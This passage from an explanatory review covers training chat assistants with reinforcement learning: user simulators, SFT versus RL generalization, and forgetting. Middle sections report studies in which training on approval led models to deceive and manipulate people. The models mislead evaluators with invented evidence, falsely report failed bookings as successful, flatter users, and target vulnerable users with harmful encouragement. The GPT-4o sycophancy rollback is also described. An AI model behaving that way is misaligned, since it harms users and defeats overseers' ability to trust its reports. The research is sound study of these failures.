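The labels are a rough guide to good behavior. An unnecessary question gets +1 if the user answers it, while a correct refusal can get −1 if the user objects. Zhao and colleagues limit the influence of such errors by giving reactions half the weight of outcomes. The labels also depend on a simulator that reports what its simulated user is doing. Real users don't report this, so developers would have to infer their reactions from their messages, which Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested.

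## Where model-free reinforcement learning fails with real users

Model-free reinforcement learning can greatly raise an assistant's training score without making the assistant more helpful to real people. Training improves the average score of conversations with a simulated user. This fails if real users behave differently from the simulated one, or if the score leaves out something users need. Developers have to find out which problem occurred, because a more realistic simulator does not correct a misleading score.

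### Simulated users are often too easy

Suppose a simulator always answers the assistant's question about duplicates, but only 60% of real users do, and the rest leave. With the simulator, asking earns 0.9 and guessing earns 0.6, so training makes the assistant ask every time. With real users, asking earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average, which is less than the 0.6 it would earn by guessing. The mistake can't show up in the training scores, because they all come from conversations with the simulator.

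Most developers build a simulator by instructing an ordinary language model to play the user. Training makes these models more helpful and explicit than real users often are, which can change how difficult a task is. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when three frontier models played the customer. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, made the tasks too hard, lowering the success rate by 16.0 and 14.9 points compared with real users.

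One reason is that language models playing the user say too much too soon. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) divided users' goals into parts and recorded when each part came up. Real users put 56% of the parts into their first message, while two models put in 70 to 77%.

Better instructions only partly close the gap between simulated and real users. In experiments on conversational search, *AutoSim* (2026) found that a model playing the user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Telling the model to be terse, or showing it real messages, changed averages like this one, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions with an AUC of at least 0.85. (AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a random simulated session as more likely to be simulated than a random real one, so guessing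 gives 0.5.) Changing the model's weights closed the remaining gap.

### One assistant trained with different simulated users

Suh and colleagues tested whether such differences matter for training by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They changed only the user simulator and kept the same judges, scoring instructions and algorithm (GRPO). The simulators all came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

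The simplest simulator, which Suh and colleagues adapted from CollabLLM, was that model with instructions to play a user. Another version took the user's first message from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT models, and role-played the user's later messages. The most elaborate role-playing version also picked a random character for each conversation, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.

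Suh and colleagues used SFT to train the fourth simulator on about 269,000 English WildChat conversations with real users, computing the loss only on the users' tokens. The simulator's conversations with the assistant also began with a real first message.

#### The study with 283 people

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. At every turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there for at least five turns. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

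| Comparison | Win rate (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-playing simulator, against the assistant before training | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with the simulator fitted to real users, against the assistant before training | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the role-playing one | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to real people. Training with the fitted simulator produced a moderate gain, about 58 wins to 42 losses per 100 comparisons. Participants often described that assistant's replies as personal and attentive to what they had said, though some found them too long. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator wrote complete, tidy drafts that many found stiff.

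Participants in this study did not try assistants trained with the better role-playing simulators. They compared assistants trained with two other simulators. Those simulators also got their first messages from different sources, so the human results alone can't show whether the fitted simulator's later messages mattered.

#### Results on WildBench

A second test helps separate these effects. WildBench contains 1,024 conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant writes the last reply in each, and three language models that played no part in training check it against a list of about eleven requirements, deciding by majority vote.

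| Simulator used in training | Requirements met (%) | Win rate against the assistant before training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.1 | – |
| Role-playing from the first message | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Role-playing after a real first message | 56.6 | 59.9 |
| The same, with varied characters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| Fitted to real users | 61.5 | 68.4 |

Starting with a real message raised the result by 3.0 points. Replacing the role-played messages after it with fitted ones added another 4.9, so the user's later behavior matters too.

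The fitted simulator's assistant had an advantage on this test because WildBench also comes from WildChat, and so from the same population of users. It had no such advantage in the Prolific study, but that study covered only writing, where the choice of simulator seems to matter most, judging by the WildBench results. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's assistant beat the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator by 12.9 points on creative writing and 10.2 on editing, but the two did not differ significantly on mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that performance on tasks with a correct answer depends mostly on the assistant's ability to solve problems, which this training barely changed.

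#### Larger simulators

Using a more capable model to role-play the user did not significantly improve the assistant. Suh and colleagues repeated the training with two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, playing the varied characters. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% before. A stronger model may write more fluently without behaving more like a real user.

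Larger fitted simulators did produce better assistants. Assistants trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. Most of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the assistant trained with the largest simulator beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time.

#### Testing with an unfamiliar user

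Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not trained with. The table gives the two training judges' average score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows results for a second simulator that they fitted to later WildChat conversations with other versions of ChatGPT.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with simplest role-playing | Trained with varied characters | Trained with fitted simulator |
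|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, varied characters | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistants would have scored about equally well in an evaluation that used only the simplest simulator, but they were up to ten points apart with the fitted simulators. Many studies test an assistant with the same simulator used to train it, as CollabLLM's automated tests did, so they can't detect this kind of overfitting.

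In conversations with the fitted simulator, the assistant trained on role-played replies to real first messages also fell further behind at later turns, when its earlier replies had led to unfamiliar situations. This resembles the compounding error of imitation learning, although the assistant had practiced on its own replies. Its training lacked the situations that a less cooperative user creates.

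Even the fitted simulator may have given too favorable a result. With it, the simplest role-playing training still raised the judges' score by 12.0 points, but people in the study had no preference for the resulting assistant. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed, but some of the gain may reflect what the judges score highly, since the same judges had scored the assistant in training.

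#### Training without a simulator

For comparison, Suh and colleagues trained another copy on single replies. They took real conversations, stopped at each user message, and had the assistant write the next reply, which the same judges scored. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, about the same as the one trained with the fitted simulator. It beat all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators, with win rates from 57.3% to 63.0%.

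Multi-turn training therefore did worse than single-turn training unless the simulated user was realistic enough. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the single-turn assistant. This small lead is in the expected direction, because only multi-turn training rewards the assistant for asking a question that helps later in the conversation. WildBench can't measure this benefit because it grades a single reply, which is what the single-turn assistant was trained to write. The study with people didn't include the single-turn assistant.

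These were small assistants, and a much stronger model might gain less or learn different habits from the same simulators. Suh and colleagues report only one training run for each combination of assistant and simulator, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. But the simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the WildBench experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant.

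### Building more realistic users

A fitted simulator is itself trained by behavior cloning, so it has the same weaknesses as a cloned assistant. As training changes the assistant, conversations become less like those in WildChat, and the simulator's replies may become unrealistic. The assistant can then learn to exploit these errors. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting new conversations between people and the changed assistant and refitting the simulator to them, much as DAgger collects new labels. They also suggest starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few turns. This limits the errors, but the simulation may end before the benefit of a good question appears.

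#### Keeping the user on task

Fitted simulators also tend to drift from the user's goal. Gul and colleagues measured how often a simulator produces a valid conversation. A valid conversation must convey at least 80% of the user's goal, end properly, and avoid basic faults such as repeating an earlier message word for word. At least one of three classifiers must also label it as real.

| User | Average share of goal conveyed (%) | Passes as real (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
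|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 after SFT | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 after SFT and reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

Their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, is an 8-billion-parameter model that went through SFT on real users' messages and then GRPO. The reward is

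quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the conversation contains any of the basic faults and 1 otherwise, so a single fault cancels the whole reward. Coverage is a language model's estimate of the share of the goal that the user conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier labels the user's messages as a real person's. The termination term rewards the simulator for ending the conversation after conveying the whole goal and penalizes it for ending earlier.

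The simulator is still weak on complicated requests. When the goal had seven parts, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% for real users.

A simulator can also be useful for training even if few of its conversations are valid. In Suh and colleagues' study, people preferred the assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fitted simulator, but only 14.1% of that simulator's conversations were valid by this measure. Gul and colleagues tested how realistic UserLM-2.0 is but didn't train assistants with it, so nobody yet knows whether its higher score leads to better assistants.

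#### Training the user to be difficult

*MIMESIS* includes that test. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator learned from human conversations and people's reports of why they wrote each message. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for 13 kinds of behavior found in real conversations, such as hiding what a good answer would look like, gradually changing the requirements, and failing to answer a clarifying question.

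Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They did better with each of the nine other simulators used in the test, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Adding notes from a coach raised the average to 31.1. The coach is a language model that is given the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, and describes how the agent's reply could have been better. As in on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the agent that is given the note then scores the original reply, and tokens that score higher because of the note get more weight in training.

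All nine test users in *MIMESIS* were language models. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, training with the simplest role-playing simulator also improved the assistant's scores with every simulator, but not its results with real people. The consistent *MIMESIS* results are encouraging, but they can't replace a test with real users.

#### Letting the simulated user rate the assistant

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before writing the next message. The assistant never sees the rating, but training can use it as the reward, which removes the need for a separate judge.

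They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with several simulators based on Gemma3-4B and tested it on WildBench. Before training, it met 28.8% of the requirements.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8 | 5.26 |
| Role-playing | Its own ratings | 40.5 | 2.10 |
| Fitted to users' messages | Separate judge | 40.6 | 5.29 |
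| Fitted to messages and ratings | Separate judge | 41.1 | 5.48 |
| Fitted to messages and ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4 | 2.45 |

The saving in compute is clear, but the differences in quality are small. Repeated sampling from the trained assistants gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.0 points. With a separate judge, Naous and colleagues found that fitting the simulator to real messages gained only 0.8 points. Suh and colleagues found a gain of 5.1 for an assistant of the same size when both simulators began with a real message. Naous and colleagues used much smaller simulators and rewarded each turn separately, and either could explain the difference. Their results also show a gain, but give much weaker support for one as large as Suh and colleagues found.

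The ratings in the training data came from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which estimated what each real user had thought. Its instructions excluded judgments that a user couldn't realistically make. Excluding them makes the simulator more lifelike, but an assistant that learns from such ratings isn't rewarded for correcting mistakes that its users can't see.

### Answers that persuade without being right

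In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a reward reflects what people notice. They used tasks with known answers, so they could compare people's approval with the truth. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models were Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, both after SFT.

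They then trained both models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they first watched people check code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

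35 experienced readers and 10 programming students evaluated answers from before and after PPO without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and they earned more for correct decisions.

| Effect of PPO | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
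| Evaluators' error rate (%) | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted (%) | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 18.3 points higher |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the models became better at winning approval and people became worse at evaluating them. In the first column, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. When answering questions, the models learned to select or invent supporting evidence. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for, and some incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

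The programming reward predicted human judgment well. Its correlation with an evaluator's verdict was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between an evaluator's verdict and actual correctness. So a reward that accurately predicts people's approval can still train a model to produce convincing mistakes. The short time limits probably made the effect larger, and the models are old and small, but people using an assistant at work may well spend even less time checking its answers.

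### Manipulating the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model with KTO, a method that learns from individual examples labeled good or bad, and collected new conversations with the updated version.

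The experiments covered four situations:

- A user with a problem such as drug use talks to a chatbot therapist, and likes replies that support the harmful behavior.
- A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
- A user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, acts on the advice, and rates the later conversation.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion.

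Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful actions, and agreed with even extreme political views. In the booking task, it sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip instead of admitting the error. Williams and colleagues had not specifically rewarded any of these tactics, and the model found them through random variation in its replies.

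They then made only some of the therapist's users vulnerable, by adding background details suggesting that these users were gullible or overly dependent. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage harmful behavior, while giving other users appropriate advice.

Being rare doesn't protect these users. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.4 for the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it by 0.4 for everyone else. Encouraging all users would change the average by 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.4 = −0.384, so training discourages it. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average by just 0.008, but within their conversations the harmful reply still does better by the full 0.4. Training acts on that difference whenever such a conversation comes up, and if the model can tell the users apart, the other conversations don't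 counteract it.

Targeting also makes the manipulation hard to detect, since it wouldn't show up in a test with ordinary users. On standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than before training.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they call the setup with harmful advice unrealistic. Their experiments show what a model can learn from such users' feedback, but not how many real users would reward what it learns. The booking task needs the weakest assumption about users, because anyone who can't see what the assistant did might reward a false report of success.

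### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this problem reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because it was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in its May 2025 post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

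The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a comparison test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

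The post doesn't measure each change's effect, so it can't show that the ratings alone caused the problem. But it does show that users' approval before release was a poor safeguard, for the same reason their ratings were a poor reward.

### A flawed reward or a flawed algorithm

A better algorithm can make the assistant worse if the reward is wrong. Suppose users rate the reply to the duplicates request immediately. 80% of them give a finished script a thumbs-up whether or not it is right, because they can't yet see which customers it removed. Only 60% give a question a thumbs-up. The true returns are still 0.6 for guessing and 0.9 for asking.

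| Assistant | Share of replies that are questions | Average rating | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| After a weak optimizer | 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| After a perfect optimizer | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The perfect optimizer gets the best ratings but produces the least helpful assistant. Williams and colleagues likewise blame the manipulation they found on the feedback rather than on KTO, their training method. They got similar results with a different method and expect stronger optimizers to manipulate more effectively.

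Gul and colleagues measured the effect of a flawed reward while training their simulator. They tried several ways of rewarding naturalness, all with the same algorithm.

| Reward for naturalness | Conversations that pass as real (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0 |
| A language model's rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0 |
| A classifier trained once | 11.3 |
| A classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8 |

Two of the rewards for sounding natural made the simulator sound much less natural than it did with no such reward. In early experiments with the fixed classifier, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns.

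An algorithm can also fail when the reward is good. PPO, for example, learned to do almost nothing in the Minecraft-like game that Laidlaw and colleagues built. The training curve helps to distinguish this kind of failure from a problem with the simulator or the reward. If the score hardly rises, the algorithm or its settings may be at fault. The simulator or the reward is the more likely cause when the score rises but users don't benefit, as happened with Suh and colleagues' simplest role-playing simulator. Training against it raised the judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5.

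### Attempts to repair the reward

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent manipulation. Mixing examples of safe behavior into the training data reduced the harm only slightly, but it improved the model's results on safety tests, so developers might wrongly believe they had solved the problem. Using language models to filter out problematic conversations before each update worked somewhat better, but in some cases it led the assistant to subtler manipulation that the filter missed.

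Misleading answers are also difficult to detect afterwards. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The same technique had almost perfectly identified flawed programs (AUC 0.993) from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did no better than chance on the misleading answers that PPO had produced by accident.

Retraining the classifier worked much better for Gul and colleagues. Each time the simulator found a new way to pass as human, the next classifier learned to recognize it. This worked because they had thousands of real conversations that defined what "natural" means. But developers have no comparable collection showing what each user needed, and users' ratings can't supply one if the users are mistaken.

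When a task's result can be checked directly, developers can reward the result instead of the user's impression of it. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used came with an average of 34 tests each, but their reward used only two. For the ticket booking, a program could check whether a reservation exists. Such checks don't cover advice, therapy or most writing, where manipulation and flattery are hardest to see.

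Developers can test for sycophancy before release, but many tests use simulated users, so their results depend on how realistic those users are. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares what real WildChat users wrote after the assistant challenged or endorsed their opinion with what a simulator wrote at the same point. Replies from the main simulator, a GPT model, changed far less in response to a challenge than real users' replies did, and often just repeated the request. Another GPT model and two Claude models behaved more like real users.

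The main simulator's objections depended much more on whether the assistant was wrong than on whether it disagreed with the user. Sometimes the simulator corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A sycophancy test needs users who insist on a mistaken opinion, which this simulator would seldom do. Showing it examples of real users' reactions didn't help. Instructions that limited what the simulated user knew restored its reaction to being challenged, but it still checked facts.

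## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared on the same model

IntentRL compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) on the same model and tested the trained models with a simulated user. Most other comparisons use mathematics, puzzles, science questions or software tools, where the prompt states the whole goal and a program checks the answer. These other comparisons show how each method changes a model, but they provide little evidence about inferring what a user wants.

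### Generalization: the original result

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with an initial round of SFT, then trained copies of it with either more SFT or PPO, using the same estimated amount of computation for each.

In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and writes an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a real city. It expresses turns as compass directions ("north") in training and as relative directions ("left") in the test. The prompt always states the current rule, so the model has all the information it needs.

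Both tasks have a text version and an image version. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also changed the images, using red suits instead of black ones and cities around the world instead of New York.

| Test after training on the original version | Before (%) | More SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
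| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new color | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL improved every result and SFT worsened every one. But the rows for new directions count single steps, and with images neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes. The last row uses a benchmark of only 18 routes, so its figures correspond to 3, 2 and 14 successes.

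RL also gave the model practice at correcting its mistakes. A checker flagged wrong equations, and the model could try again, up to five times per hand. The SFT examples contained only perfect first answers. In a separate experiment with the text version of the card game, RL gained 0.48 points on the new card values with a single check and 5.99 points with ten. Much of RL's advantage in that experiment therefore came from practice at revising answers.

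Chu and colleagues tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's messages. The model still got worse on the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, rather than its data, causes memorization. But those records also used only one rule for the face cards.

### Generalization: stronger SFT baselines

If every training prompt says that a jack counts as 10, a model can learn the game without using that sentence. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on moves named "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model chose correctly in 98% of the original puzzles, but in none when the prompt renamed the moves 1 to 4.

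With the same new prompt, scoring the answers by the old names brought success back to 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles but had stopped using the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies, varying the rules across training prompts and adding worked reasoning to the answers. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in the card game. The third test uses the same new values that Chu and colleagues used.

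| Training | Original rule (%) | Face cards count as 5 (%) | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 (%) | Five cards instead of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem when the new values were small numbers, but hardly helped on the original study's test. Fixing it there required worked reasoning, probably because the model had to calculate with numbers above 10 that its training answers had never contained.

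SFT benefited from RL in this comparison, because its worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on the same task. Lin and colleagues kept only that model's correct answers. Their RL baseline was also weak in places. A Llama model trained with RL solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, compared with 92% after SFT on bare answers. The Sokoban reward gave full reward only for the expert's move, so it penalized other good moves much as imitation does. On the five-card test, however, Llama scored 37% with RL and 23% with the best version of SFT.

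*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning, and adds that a well-known comparison on mathematics stopped SFT after relatively few passes through the data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the SFT examples to try to narrow the gap for models that read images.

The amount of data matters too. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. GRPO raised the average score on those twelve from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct answer per problem did about as well as GRPO on mathematics but worse on the rest. However, GRPO sampled eight answers per problem, so it had far more text to learn from.

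Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other kinds of reasoning. It matched RL when the dataset grew to about 138,000 answers, the total RL had produced, including 98,000 wrong ones. Wrong answers may have helped because they still contain correct steps. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of answers from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, outperformed RL.

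Part of the original gap in these experiments may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7 and a model trained with SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10, so the SFT model was probably writing answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

The original SFT baseline used a single rule and bare answers, with no practice at revising, so it was too weak to support a general claim that SFT memorizes. The study does support the narrower claim that when training prompts never vary, SFT can teach a model to ignore instructions it would still follow after RL. Similarly, if all of an assistant's demonstrations carried the same instruction, such as "keep answers short", it could learn to keep answers short even when a user later asks for something else.

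### Forgetting and the KL divergence

Training on a new task can damage skills a model already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that at equal performance on the new task, RL damages old skills less than SFT does. It also found that the KL divergence between the model before and after training, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts the damage.

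The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If π₀ is the base model, π the trained model and *y* a possible reply, then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Suppose the base model responds to the request for a script that "removes duplicates" with a script 80% of the time and a question 20% of the time. Three trained models would have these divergences:

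| Probability of script / question after training | Calculation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.8 ln 1 + 0.2 ln 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) | 0.19 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.8 ln(0.8/0.01) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.99) | 3.19 |

The divergence becomes large when training nearly eliminates a reply that the base model often gave. It also depends on the order of the two models. Swapping them in the last row gives 1.54, and the usual RL penalty for moving away from the starting model uses this swapped order.

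#### The experiments

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. For RL they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. They tested the language models' old skills on six general benchmarks, which covered areas such as common sense, programming and following instructions.

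Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new task and keeping old skills. A single pair of runs could mislead, because a higher learning rate may teach the new task faster but do more damage to old skills. The old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved with RL, but declined with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. SFT on models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off, although the larger models started from a higher level.

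To test the explanation further, they built a problem small enough to train a network on hundreds of times. The network learned to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for an image of a 4. It had already learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and this was the skill it could forget. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever method had trained the network. The size of the change in the network's weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

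In this small problem, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct answers would change the network least. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off. So SFT can avoid causing more forgetting than RL, but it tends to cause more when its demonstrations are far from what the model would have written.

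#### Why on-policy training stays close

RL trains a model on replies it already gives. Suppose a task has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.3. An idealized form of RL samples answers, keeps the correct ones and fits the model to them exactly. The new probabilities are 0.86 for A and 0.14 for B, the same six-to-one ratio as before.

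The divergence from the new model to the base model is then ln(1/0.7) = 0.36, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on an expert who always gives the same right answer also produces a model that is always right, but the divergence is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 if that answer is A and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 if it is B.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to the closest policy of this kind, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The proof also uses the divergence from the new model to the base model, whereas the opposite direction predicted forgetting best in their experiments. The direction used in the proof did almost as well, explaining 93% of the variation in forgetting on the digit problem.

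RL also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. To test whether this or the use of the model's own answers explains why RL causes less forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, including one that used only correct answers. A method that used right and wrong answers from other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so the source of the answers mattered more than whether wrong ones were included.

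#### Later tests and exceptions

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, also found that GRPO forgets less than SFT and that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model forgets less than ordinary SFT. But the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. In some cases a larger divergence came with less forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise found that KL divergence alone does not fully explain forgetting. In its tests on science questions, SFT learned the new task faster but disrupted more of the internal circuits the model had relied on.

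The KL penalty that developers often add to RL doesn't appear to be the main protection against forgetting. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports no large drop in performance after removing it from GRPO. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot models were trained on one task after another with RL, but much more with SFT.

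However, RL does not always prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-reading models on a sequence of five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Both RL and SFT caused severe forgetting of the earlier tasks. The researchers chose datasets from 2025 because one earlier study used data released two to seven years before its model. That data may have been included in pretraining, which would make it easier to retain.

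They argue that the relevant KL divergence is the one on the old task, and prove that

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 1,000 tokens and D = 0.0001, the loss can't exceed 0.22. The divergence on the new task is a good substitute only if the two tasks are similar. This may explain the conflicting results, since general benchmarks test skills from a long period of earlier training, while the sequence of five tasks tests skills the model has only just learned.

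One study in this group measured helpfulness. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that their helpfulness and safety scores fell as the KL divergence grew. The drop was smaller for larger models. This is a reason for developers who train an assistant on mathematics to check that it is still helpful and safe. The scores came from reward models, though, so we can't tell from them how many users would notice the drop.

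### Selecting behavior and improving it

RL can raise a model's score by making it use its existing abilities more often or by improving those abilities. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separated these effects by controlling which strategies a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned before RL.

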